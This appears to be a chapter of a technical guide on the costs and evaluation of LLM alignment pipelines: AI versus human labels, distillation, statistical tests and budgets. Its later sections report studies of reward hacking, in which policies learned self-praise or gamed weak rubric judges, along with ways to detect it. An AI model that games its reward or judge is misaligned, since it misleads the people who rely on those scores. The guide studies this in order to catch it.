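*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) raises a more basic objection to training on AI labels. Many open projects did SFT on answers from a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, and then took preference labels from a stronger one, such as GPT-4. The policy improved in the second stage, and the projects credited the preference training. The paper argues that most of the improvement came from the change of teacher. In its experiments, SFT on GPT-4's own answers gave better results than the existing two-stage pipelines.

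If they are right, a team that can afford a strong labeller might not need the second stage, because it could ask the same model to write the answers. At GPT-5.2 Pro's prices, a 500-token answer costs about $0.09, not counting any reasoning tokens, compared with $0.055 for a label. SFT on such answers needs no pairs, reference model or rollouts.

Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, trained models to extract the statements on which two news stories or reviews agree, conflict or differ. They compared SFT on correct extractions, DPO with the correct extraction preferred over a 1-billion-parameter model's attempt, and reinforcement learning with an automatic check. SFT gave the largest gains. Imitation was enough here, but one would expect it to do well on a task with a known right answer.

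In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a labeller no larger than the policy still improved the policy's summaries. This is the best evidence against the strong version of the argument, because a change of teacher can't explain the gain.

Two other studies from 2024 show weaker labellers working, though neither answers the objection directly:

- *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) uses the 13-billion-parameter Llama2-Chat as the labeller. It first answers the question itself, then criticises the two candidates by comparison with its own answer, and only then chooses. Policies trained on its labels improved on benchmarks. However, Llama2-Chat had already been through RLHF, so it may have been passing on what it learned there.
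- *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trains a small labeller on some human-labelled pairs and has it label the rest, as Afzali and colleagues did later. Here the new information comes from people, so the labeller doesn't have to be stronger than anything.

Imitation also gives the policy no examples of what to avoid, which is probably why Zhang and colleagues' coding model gained so little from training on its best answers alone. Yao and colleagues got a similar result from SFT on the 951 good answers in their filtered set. The model scored 7.29, below both its starting score of 7.41 and the 7.50 it reached with KTO, though the SFT run also updated all the weights, while the KTO run used LoRA. Both models were imitating their own answers, which is quite different from imitating GPT-4's.

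Sharma and colleagues' point seems right about many of the pipelines they criticised, but not as a general rule. It suggests a check that takes little compute. Before starting preference training with a strong labeller, a team can have that labeller write a few thousand answers, do SFT on them and see how much is left to gain.

### On-policy distillation

SFT on a stronger model's answers is a simple form of distillation with a known weakness. The smaller model is trained only to continue text that the stronger model wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes.

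On-policy distillation fixes this by having the policy write the answers. The teacher then reads each answer and calculates how probable it would have made every token. One common version minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\;\sum_t \Big[\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{T}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

where π_T is the teacher. This is the KL penalty from the RLHF objective, with the teacher in place of the reference model and with no reward. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the difference is 2.3, and training makes that token less probable. If the teacher would have given it 0.8, the difference is −0.47, and training makes it more probable.

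A reward network gives one score for a 1,000-token answer, whereas the teacher model gives a signal for every token, including the one where the answer went wrong. The teacher needs only a single forward pass over the answer to produce these signals.

With N parameters in the policy and M in the teacher, the arithmetic is 8N + 2M per token. This is how it compares for an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, before activations and caches:

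| Method | FLOP per token | Memory | Rollouts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20N | 288 GB | Yes | Labels and a reward network |
| DPO | 8N | 144 GB | No | Labels |
| On-policy distillation | 16N | 192 GB | Yes | A teacher's token probabilities |

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Alibaba, 2025) has the best-known cost comparison. The Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on a teacher model's answers and continued its training in two ways, using only maths and coding problems.

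| Training | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 55.6% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU-hours, which saved about $44,000 at $2.74 per GPU-hour. Running a large teacher model on every answer takes more arithmetic per token than checking the answer automatically, so the saving must come from needing far fewer answers. Distillation also raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. The distilled model had apparently learned to solve some problems that it couldn't solve before, which is hard to achieve by rewarding only answers the model already writes.

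The tenfold saving may not carry over to ordinary alignment. The comparison covered only one model size and used problems with checkable answers, so neither method was affected by a reward network's mistakes. The 1,800 GPU-hours also exclude the compute used to train the teacher, which had itself been through reinforcement learning. The Qwen team could spread that compute over a whole family of smaller models, but a team without a teacher would have to train one first.

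Using somebody else's open model as the teacher avoids that expense, but the teacher has to give a probability for each token of text it didn't write, which many closed models don't offer. It should also use the same tokeniser as the policy, and it has to be in memory during training or on a nearby server. The larger of the two teachers that Qwen used for its small models has 235 billion parameters and takes 470 GB in 16-bit precision, which requires six H100s.

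Distillation removes the need for labels and a reward network, but it still requires a large teacher model, and the policy learns the teacher's preferences along with its skills. If the teacher flatters users or refuses harmless requests, the policy will learn to do the same. A team still has to collect preference labels if it wants behaviour that no available teacher shows.

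## Testing whether a cheaper pipeline harmed the model

A smaller labeller, a smaller reward network or a switch to DPO can make the policy worse without visible signs during training. The reward curve is little help, because the cheaper component often produces it. A team has to compare the policy from the cheaper pipeline with one from the original pipeline.

### Setting up the comparison

1. Fix either the budget or the quality target before training. With a fixed budget, the question is which policy is better. With a fixed target, it is which pipeline gets there for less. Write down how much quality the saving would be worth.
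2. Start both pipelines from the same SFT model and the same training prompts, and change one component at a time.
3. Train each version with several random seeds.
4. Pick a checkpoint from each run using validation prompts, then compare the chosen checkpoints on test prompts that served no other purpose.
5. Use a judge that took no part in labelling, scoring rollouts or picking checkpoints. Hide which policy wrote which answer, and randomise the order, since judges can favour a position.

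For the fourth step, Lee and colleagues shortlisted four high-reward checkpoints from each run. They had a language model compare each checkpoint with the SFT model, then read a dozen examples themselves and chose one checkpoint per run. People then ranked the final policies' answers to unseen prompts.

Training with several seeds is expensive, so many studies use only one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained each configuration once because of limited compute, and note that their error bars cover only the choice of test prompts. Suppose win rates vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a three-point gap could easily be due to chance, however many answers people judge. Detecting a three-point gap reliably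 would take about seven runs of each pipeline.

An AI can do much of the judging if people check a sample. Xie and colleagues had people check GPT-4o's judgements on 100 pairs of answers from their policy before and after training. Leaving out ties, people and GPT-4o preferred the same answer in 69 of 72 pairs. These pairs were easy to judge because the trained policy was much better, so agreement would probably be lower for two similar policies. Language models may also favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examines this by having eight models rank one another's answers to 620 medical questions. Using a judge from a different model family than the labeller and the policy avoids the most obvious version of the problem.

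*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a useful check on the test itself, comparing two sets of answers from the same model. The win rate should be close to 50%. If it isn't, something is wrong with the set-up.

### Correcting for length

A policy can win comparisons just by writing longer answers. Lee and colleagues corrected for this with a logistic regression. For each comparison, it predicts the probability p that the judge prefers policy A from the ratio of the two answers' lengths:

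$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\frac{\text{length of A's answer}}{\text{length of B's answer}}$$

After fitting a and b, they set the ratio to 1 to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length. Their RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and the SFT model's averaged 132, a ratio of 1.24. Values of about −1.83 for a and 2.19 for b would fit the published results, giving a win rate of 71% at a ratio of 1.24 and 59% at a ratio of 1.

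Correcting for length raised RLAIF's share of harmless answers from 88% to 91%. It lowered RLAIF's win rate against RLHF from 50% to 47%, even though their summaries differed in average length by only 2%. The corrected figures are probably uncertain by a few points.

The method also assumes that the regression captures the true effect of length. A longer summary may be better because it includes something important, and the correction can remove that improvement too, so it makes sense to report both the corrected and uncorrected figures. If they lead to different decisions, the team can train both policies to write answers of similar length and compare the policies again.

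*Towards Spec Learning* (2026) uses a common variant that replaces the ratio with the difference in length and estimates the win rate when that difference is zero. In that paper, the correction moved win rates by at most six points and never changed the winner.

### How many comparisons to buy

If policy A's true win rate is p, the number of independent comparisons needed to distinguish it from 50% is

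$$n = \frac{\big(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big)^2}{(p-0.5)^2} \approx \frac{1.96}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

The 1.96 in the first formula sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The second formula also contains 1.96, but only by coincidence. For a win rate of 53%, n is about 2,180 human comparisons, which would cost about $1,460 at $0.67 each, or $650 at *AlpacaFarm*'s price of $0.30.

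| True win rate | Comparisons, 80% power | Comparisons, 90% power | Cost at 80% power and $0.67 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 85 | 113 | $57 |
| 60% | 190 | 260 | $130 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 | $520 |
| 53% | 2,180 | 2,910 | $1,460 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,560 | $3,280 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 | $13,100 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of comparisons needed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026; not the first author of *RLAIF vs. RLHF*) uses the same rule at 90% power and suggests estimating the win rate from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In one example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, which implies about 731 judgments. But a pilot of that size has a standard error of seven points, so the true win rate could easily be 50% or 60%. It is safer to base the number of comparisons on the smallest loss that would change the decision.

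Testing the two policies against each other also takes far fewer comparisons than testing each against the SFT model. Distinguishing win rates of 71% and 73% over SFT would take about 7,900 comparisons for each policy, if each were tested on different prompts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same two policies would win about 47.5% and 52.5% of their direct comparisons, a difference that takes about 3,200 comparisons to detect.

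A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the two policies are equally good. With 200 comparisons, a win rate of exactly 50% has a 95% interval from 43% to 57%, so the cheaper policy could still be seriously worse. A team should instead decide how large a drop in win rate it would accept, such as three points, and adopt the saving only if the whole 95% interval for the cheaper policy's win rate is above 47%. If the two policies are equally good, 2,180 comparisons give an 80% chance of passing this test.

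These numbers assume independent judgments. Lee and colleagues had three people rate each of about 2,000 sets of answers, and ratings of the same set tend to agree. With m ratings per item and a correlation of ρ between them, n ratings are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If ratings of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, 6,000 ratings can be only as informative as 3,000 independent ones. Money is therefore usually better spent on rating new prompts than on collecting more ratings of the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for this clustering, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. If a reported standard error is half its correct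 size, the test would have needed four times as many comparisons to reach the reported precision. *evalci* also corrects for testing several cost-saving changes at once, which matters because five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Repeatedly checking an ordinary test and stopping when it becomes significant also produces false alarms. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that a team can check after every judgment. Each policy has a running score that starts at 1. At one setting, a win multiplies the score by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. Testing ends when either score reaches 20, which limits the chance of picking the worse policy to 5%. If one policy wins 60% of the time, this takes about 150 comparisons on average, while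 a fixed-length test planned for a 53% win rate would use all 2,180. If the policies are nearly equal, as a team with a cheaper pipeline hopes, the test may never end, so it needs a maximum number of comparisons.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues save more by choosing prompts on which people are likely to have a clear preference, which let them rank models with 7–22% of the full evaluation budget. The 2026 paper on human judgments gives less reason to expect savings from choosing prompts, because in most of its comparisons the difference was small and spread across all kinds of prompts.

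### When the reward rises and quality falls

Once a policy starts to exploit the reward network's errors, the measured reward keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying for thousands of human labels. A reward network with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its score counted as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained reward networks with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then used PPO to optimise a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against them. True quality followed the curve

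$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where D_KL is the policy's divergence from its starting point, α is the strength of the early gain and β is how fast exploitation reduces it. The peak comes at log d = α/β − 1, where quality equals βd.

Larger reward networks had a smaller β, while α hardly changed. With made-up values of 0.5 for α and 0.20 for β, quality peaks at a divergence of 20. If a larger network lowers β to 0.18, the peak moves to a divergence of 35 and is 19% higher. A smaller reward network therefore makes the best possible policy worse, and training has to stop sooner to get it.

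Some of their other results also matter for a cheaper pipeline:

- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward networks of every size were barely better than chance. Going through the same data four times didn't help, but four times as much data did.
- A stronger KL penalty acted like stopping earlier. It didn't raise the true quality available at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.
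- Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at nearly the same divergence, which gives some support for testing a saving on a small policy first.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of the number of labels with newer models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward network to supply the labels, and trained networks with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of them. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. On that curve, going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels adds 88% as much gain as going from 1,000 to 10,000, but requires ten times as many additional labels.

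In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the safe divergence also grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, so a team that cuts its labels should expect to stop earlier than it did before. The exact divergence doesn't carry over to PPO, because Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than selecting answers does for the same gain. Dropping the reward network doesn't avoid the problem, since Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found the same rise and fall with direct methods such as DPO.

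The practical test is to save perhaps ten checkpoints, have an independent judge compare each with the SFT model on the same few hundred prompts, and plot the results next to the training reward. The place to stop training is where the two curves diverge.

### Reward hacking when a judge follows a rubric

A policy can also exploit the weaknesses of a judge that follows a rubric. These are hard to study because nobody knows them all in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted a known one. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the reward

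$$J = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where J_clean is an ordinary rubric score and b is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The policy saw only the total. The researchers recorded both parts and dated the start of hacking to the step when the bonus had clearly pulled the total above the clean score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

Hacking appeared in six of eight runs. The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature occurred in good and bad answers early in training. A value above 1 means it was more common in good ones.

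| Training data | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Detection agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |

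The policy found a weakness sooner when the feature was already correlated with good answers. A short trial run can therefore miss a problem that would appear 400 steps later.

The detection agent is a language model that reads the training log, which contains prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what feature the policy is exploiting and counts how often it occurs. It then narrows down the step at which the count began to rise sharply. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases, probably because a blessing or a self-compliment looks harmless until it appears across many answers. Each of the six runs contained hacking with a single planted feature, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

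A general benchmark can fail to show the damage. The policy that learned self-praise from instruction data saw its score on an instruction-following test fall from 31.7 to 23.7, while the same training without the planted bonus raised the score to 33.3. However, on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, the self-praising policy scored 10.5, slightly above the original model's 10.3.

Mahmoud and colleagues studied weaknesses that judges already have. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and calculated the share that three frontier models from different companies all rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong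 one. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy kept improving.

They also found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learns the rubric's criteria, the gap between the two probabilities closes. When learning stalls, the gap stops closing or widens again. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three-model panel's score peaked. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show when to stop.

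Using a strong judge doesn't make up for a bad rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they followed the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. In at least one of the final comparisons, judges should therefore choose the better answer without a rubric.

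### What each saving tends to get wrong

A small labeller makes systematic errors, which the policy then learns. One sign of this is that adding more AI labels soon stops improving the policy. The best check is to have people rate accuracy separately from overall preference, because they can prefer a fluent response that contains a mistake. Lee and colleagues noticed that their RLHF summaries sometimes invented details, such as an age the post never mentioned, while some RLAIF summaries had run-on sentences. Ratings of 70 examples showed no significant difference between the two methods, but a test that small would reliably detect a difference only if one method won at least about 67% of comparisons.

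Comparing a small reward network's scores with an independent judge's at successive checkpoints will reveal whether the policy is exploiting the network. The network's accuracy on a fixed set of answers won't show this.

Training on old rollouts saves time but can slow learning or make it unstable. A plot of independently measured quality against GPU-hours shows whether the trade was worthwhile. The largest importance ratios in each batch give an earlier warning of instability.

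With DPO on fixed preference pairs, the policy can improve at ranking held-out pairs while the answers it generates get worse. The test therefore has to use newly generated answers, including some to prompts unlike those in the training data.

### Refusals, harmful answers and rare failures

An average win rate can hide a complete failure on a small group of prompts. If 1% of prompts are about medication and the policy from the cheaper pipeline loses every comparison on them, its overall win rate falls only from 50% to 49.5%. Detecting that drop would take about 78,000 comparisons, but testing ten medication prompts separately would make the failure obvious.

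Pairwise comparison also suits safety badly. Lee and colleagues found many pairs in which both answers were equally safe, so they had people rate each answer separately as harmless or harmful. A safety test should report at least two rates:

- harmful compliance, meaning how often the policy helps with requests it should refuse
- false refusals, meaning how often it refuses harmless requests, especially ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer

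Detecting small changes in these rates requires large samples. Distinguishing a harmful-compliance rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 prompts per policy. If a policy produces no failures on n prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

An AI judge makes it affordable to test thousands of answers, but when failures are rare, most of the answers it flags can be safe. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. It would flag about 11 of every 1,000 answers, and only about one of those would be harmful. People should check every flagged answer, plus a random sample of the others to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

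### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises while an independent judge's score falls | The policy is exploiting the reward network or judge | Judge earlier checkpoints, then repeat with a stronger network or judge |
| The win rate drops sharply after length correction | The labeller or judge favours long answers | Train both policies to similar lengths and compare again |
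| One phrase or format spreads through high-scoring answers | The policy has found a weakness in the judge | Remove the phrase and score the same answers again |
| The policy wins with the rubric but loses without it | The rubric leaves out errors and padding | Add penalties for both and retrain |
| Steps are faster, but quality per GPU-hour doesn't improve | The rollouts are too old | Repeat with a lag of at most one update |
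| Accuracy on held-out pairs rises while new answers get worse | The fixed pairs no longer resemble the policy's answers | Label a few hundred fresh pairs and train on them |
| Harmful answers become rarer and false refusals more common | The labels reward refusing | Read the labelled pairs in which one answer is a refusal |
| Seeds differ as much as pipelines do | Random variation between runs | Add seeds before adding test prompts |
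| The win rate is near 50% with a wide interval | Too few comparisons | Continue to the planned number |

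## A complete budget, including failed runs and evaluation

What a saving is worth depends on the rest of the bill. Cheaper labels can halve the cost of one pipeline and make no visible difference to another. The example below costs four pipelines on the same assumptions:

- The policy, reward network, critic and reference model each have 8 billion parameters.
- The team has 50,000 preference pairs, with 300-token prompts and 500-token answers.
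- The online stage uses 200,000 rollouts, and every kind of training makes one pass over its data.
- A GPU-hour costs $2 and delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's peak. That is 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour.
- The AI labeller or judge has 32 billion parameters and costs $0.29 per million input tokens and $0.59 per million output tokens, the July 2026 prices that Banerjee and colleagues used.

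At the October 2026 market price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, everything that runs on the team's own GPUs would cost 37% more.

| Part | Calculation | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 50,000 × $0.67 | – | $33,500 |
| Human labels at the higher price | 50,000 × $1.30 | – | $65,000 |
| AI labels | 100,000 calls, 1,500 tokens in and 200 out | – | $55 |
| Reward-network training | 80 million tokens × 6N | 2.7 | $5 |
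| PPO | 160 million tokens × 20N, plus generation | 59–89 | $119–$178 |
| DPO | 80 million tokens × 8N | 3.6 | $7 |
| Judging every rollout | 200,000 calls, 1,000 tokens in and 200 out | – | $82 |

The labeller reads each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and each time it also reads the prompt and about 200 tokens of instructions. The judge reads only one answer at a time.

In the PPO stage, the work outside generation needs 20N FLOP per token, or 17.8 GPU-hours in total. If generation takes 70% of the time, those 17.8 hours are the other 30%, so the whole stage takes 59 GPU-hours. If generation takes 80%, the stage takes 89. A better guess for chat answers is that generation takes 56%, in which case the stage would take 40 GPU-hours and cost $81, so the range in the table is cautious.

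### Four pipelines

| Pipeline | Labels | Reward training | PPO or DPO | Judge calls | Total | Largest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, reward network, PPO | $33,500 | $5 | $119–$178 | – | about $33,650 | Labels, over 99% |
| AI labels, reward network, PPO | $55 | $5 | $119–$178 | – | $179–$238 | PPO, 66–75% |
| AI labels, DPO | $55 | – | $7 | – | $62 | Labels, 89% |
| 32B judge, PPO | – | – | $115–$174 | $82 | $197–$256 | PPO, 58–68% |

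PPO is slightly cheaper in the last row because there is no reward network to run.

With human labels, GPU costs are a small part of the budget. Making PPO twice as fast would save less than $90 out of $33,650. Even at *AlpacaFarm*'s price of $0.30 per pair, labels would cost $15,000 and make up about 99% of the total. A team could save more by reducing the number of labels or changing who supplies them.

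With AI labels, the same PPO run becomes the largest cost, and generation accounts for 46–60% of the total. Making generation twice as fast would save $41–$71, about as much as getting the labels for free. With DPO, labels are again the largest cost, but the whole pipeline is so cheap that optimising it further would save little money.

The table leaves out the 100,000 answers that make up the pairs. Generating them would cost $5.50 at the hosted price of an 8-billion-parameter model in Banerjee and colleagues' accounts ($0.05 per million input tokens and $0.08 per million output tokens). At the same prices, 200,000 rollouts would cost $11, compared with $83–$142 for generation within PPO here. A hosting company can keep its GPUs busy with requests from many customers, while an online stage waits for its slowest answers before each update. The gap is another sign that the PPO estimate is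 high for short answers.

### Reward network or judge

Scoring 200,000 rollouts with the reward network costs about $4, so the judge costs an extra $78 per run. The break-even formula then gives

$$n = \frac{\$55 + \$5}{\$82 - \$4} \approx 0.8$$

The reward network therefore pays for itself before the first run ends, though it saves only $17 on that run. With a smaller judge, at the 8-billion-parameter price, judging a run costs $13, and the reward network would need about six runs to pay for itself.

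If people supply the labels, n rises to about 430 runs. That number is less useful than it looks, because a reward network trained on human labels and a judge that wasn't given them train the policy toward different preferences.

### Longer answers, a larger policy, more runs

The next table changes one assumption at a time. To keep it readable, generation takes 75% of PPO time in every row.

| Change | Human labels, PPO | AI labels, PPO | AI labels, DPO | 32B judge, PPO |
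|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $33,600 | $203 | $62 | $220 |
| 2,000-token answers | $33,900 | $567 | $163 | $567 |
| All four models at 70B | $34,800 | $1,346 | $118 | $1,295 |
| 20 runs on the same labels | $36,300 | $2,905 | $198 | $4,405 |

Making the answers four times as long makes the AI-labelled PPO pipeline only 2.8 times as expensive, because the prompts stay the same length. The true increase would be larger, because the estimate ignores the compute used by attention and the longer wait for the slowest answers. The figure in the human column of this row is also too low, because labellers would want more money to read 4,000 tokens per pair.

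At 70 billion parameters, DPO training ($62) costs more than its labels ($55) for the first time. The judge also becomes slightly cheaper than the reward network, because a 70-billion-parameter reward network is expensive to train and run. Keeping the reward network at 8 billion parameters would avoid this expense. OpenAI similarly kept the reward network small for InstructGPT.

After 20 runs, the judge has cost $1,500 more than the reward network. In the pipeline that uses human labels, the labels still account for 92% of the total cost and cost as much as about 236 PPO runs.

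Using LoRA barely changes these totals. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) estimates the arithmetic of a LoRA update as a fraction

$$f = a + (1-a)\,\frac{N_{\text{LoRA}}}{N}, \qquad a = 0.85$$

of a full update. With LoRA matrices 2% the size of the model, f is 0.853, so updates need 15% less arithmetic. That may be pessimistic. By the 6N rule, LoRA skips the 2N FLOP that calculate gradients for the frozen weights, which is a third of an update. Either way, updates are 12N of the 20N outside generation, so the whole PPO stage gets only 2–5% cheaper. Its main benefit is still the lower memory use.

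### How far real runs are from the arithmetic

Forty per cent utilisation is achievable: *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 41% for pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model. But the team tuned its software for months of training on a thousand GPUs, and small alignment runs are rarely tuned as carefully. In its cost estimates, the research group Epoch AI assumes 15–35% for pretraining and SFT, and 5–20% for reinforcement learning.

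The PPO estimate fits the second range. The example needs 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP including generation, so completing it in 59–89 GPU-hours means an overall utilisation of 9–13%. At 5% utilisation, the stage would take 158 GPU-hours and cost $317.

The DPO estimate looks too low. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model nine times on 60,000 pairs, using 169 H100-hours. That is about 19 H100-hours per run, which scales to about 16 for 50,000 pairs, more than four times the 3.6 in the example.

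Longer pairs, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, may explain part of the difference, but they can't explain all of it. Nine runs with a 14-billion-parameter model took 165 hours, slightly less than with the 8-billion-parameter one, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters still took a third as long. Something other than arithmetic must have taken much of the time. The first causes to suspect are that each GPU processed one pair at a time and that the larger models were spread over four GPUs, which had to keep exchanging weights.

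A sensible budget for a first attempt at DPO is therefore about $31 per run instead of $7. PPO has more parts that can be slow, so its estimate should also include a margin.

### Why one run is never enough

Mahadik and colleagues ran DPO more than a hundred times with different values of β and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. For a 4-billion-parameter model, they estimated that the best combination would beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons. That gap is larger than DPO's whole improvement over SFT, a win rate of 73.3%, and the worst settings left the model worse than it was after SFT. A team that trains once with borrowed settings could easily conclude that DPO doesn't work.

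Most of the obvious shortcuts for choosing settings failed:

- The loss on held-out pairs was a poor guide. For the smallest model, it selected the setting with the worst chat scores.
- Settings didn't carry over between datasets. For the two largest models, the best of nine settings on one dataset was the worst on the other.
- Settings didn't reliably carry over between model sizes either. The best choice at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst at 4 billion.

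Short runs on the actual model worked better. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings had a correlation of 0.63–0.90 with the final ranking. Running nine settings for 30% of the data and finishing only the best two takes the compute of 4.1 full runs instead of nine. The correlation was lowest for the largest model, so a team working at that size should probably finish three or four. Each setting had only one seed, so some of the differences may be luck.

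Lambert recommends even more runs for a final model: about ten learning rates over a wide range, a second sweep over the best part of that range, and several seeds for the best few settings.

### What evaluation adds

Each of those runs needs evaluating. Mahadik and colleagues used 8,454 H100-hours for training and 3,395 for evaluation, or 29% of the total. At $2 per H100-hour, the evaluation cost $6,790. They tested intermediate and final checkpoints on eleven benchmarks and used two AI judges for the chat tests.

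The 29% is an average over very different cases. On the larger of the two datasets, evaluation took 18% of the compute for the 14-billion-parameter model and 64% for the 0.6-billion-parameter one. On the smaller dataset, where training was short, it took 47% across all sizes. The compute needed to test a model depends little on the training method, so training with less compute raises the share that goes to evaluation.

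Repeating tests adds to the compute budget. In Lambert's figures from Olmo 3, the same model's score on GPQA, a science test, varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.48 points, which alone could produce a two-point gap between two equally good models. The coding test LiveCodeBench was also noisy, but averaging ten runs reduced the standard deviation to 0.29 points. Averaging ten runs reduces noise on any benchmark, but it takes ten times the compute. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the variation was only 0.22 points, so repeating it would mostly waste compute.

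### The example as a project

The following budget applies these overheads to the two AI-labelled pipelines. It assumes a sweep of ten learning rates, a narrower sweep of five, and three final runs with different seeds. It also assumes that one PPO run in five fails halfway, in line with the failure rate Abas and colleagues saw. Evaluation takes 9.6 GPU-hours per run, as it did for the 8-billion-parameter model on the smaller dataset. People then compare the chosen policy with the old one 2,180 times, at $0.30 per comparison, which is enough to detect a win rate of 53%.

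| Item | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels and reward-network training | $61 | $55 |
| 15 tuning runs | $2,133 | $107 |
| 3 final runs | $427 | $21 |
| Crashed runs | $256 | – |
| Automatic evaluation of 18 models | $344 | $344 |
| Human comparisons | $654 | $654 |
| Total | $3,875 | $1,181 |

Each project costs about 19 times as much as a single run of its pipeline. Training accounts for 73% of the PPO project's cost, while testing accounts for 84% of the DPO project's. In the DPO project, the human comparisons cost more than everything else combined. If DPO runs at the slower, measured speed, the project's total rises to about $1,600, well under half of the PPO project's.

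Buying human labels would add $33,445 to the cost of the PPO project and make up 90% of the new total. This suggests that a team that wants human labels should first tune the pipeline with AI labels, then buy human ones once the settings are roughly right. The best settings may change with the new labels, so the team would still need a short second sweep.

The table does not include salaries. An engineer at $100 an hour costs more in one working week than the whole PPO budget, which is a good reason to choose the method that needs less supervision.

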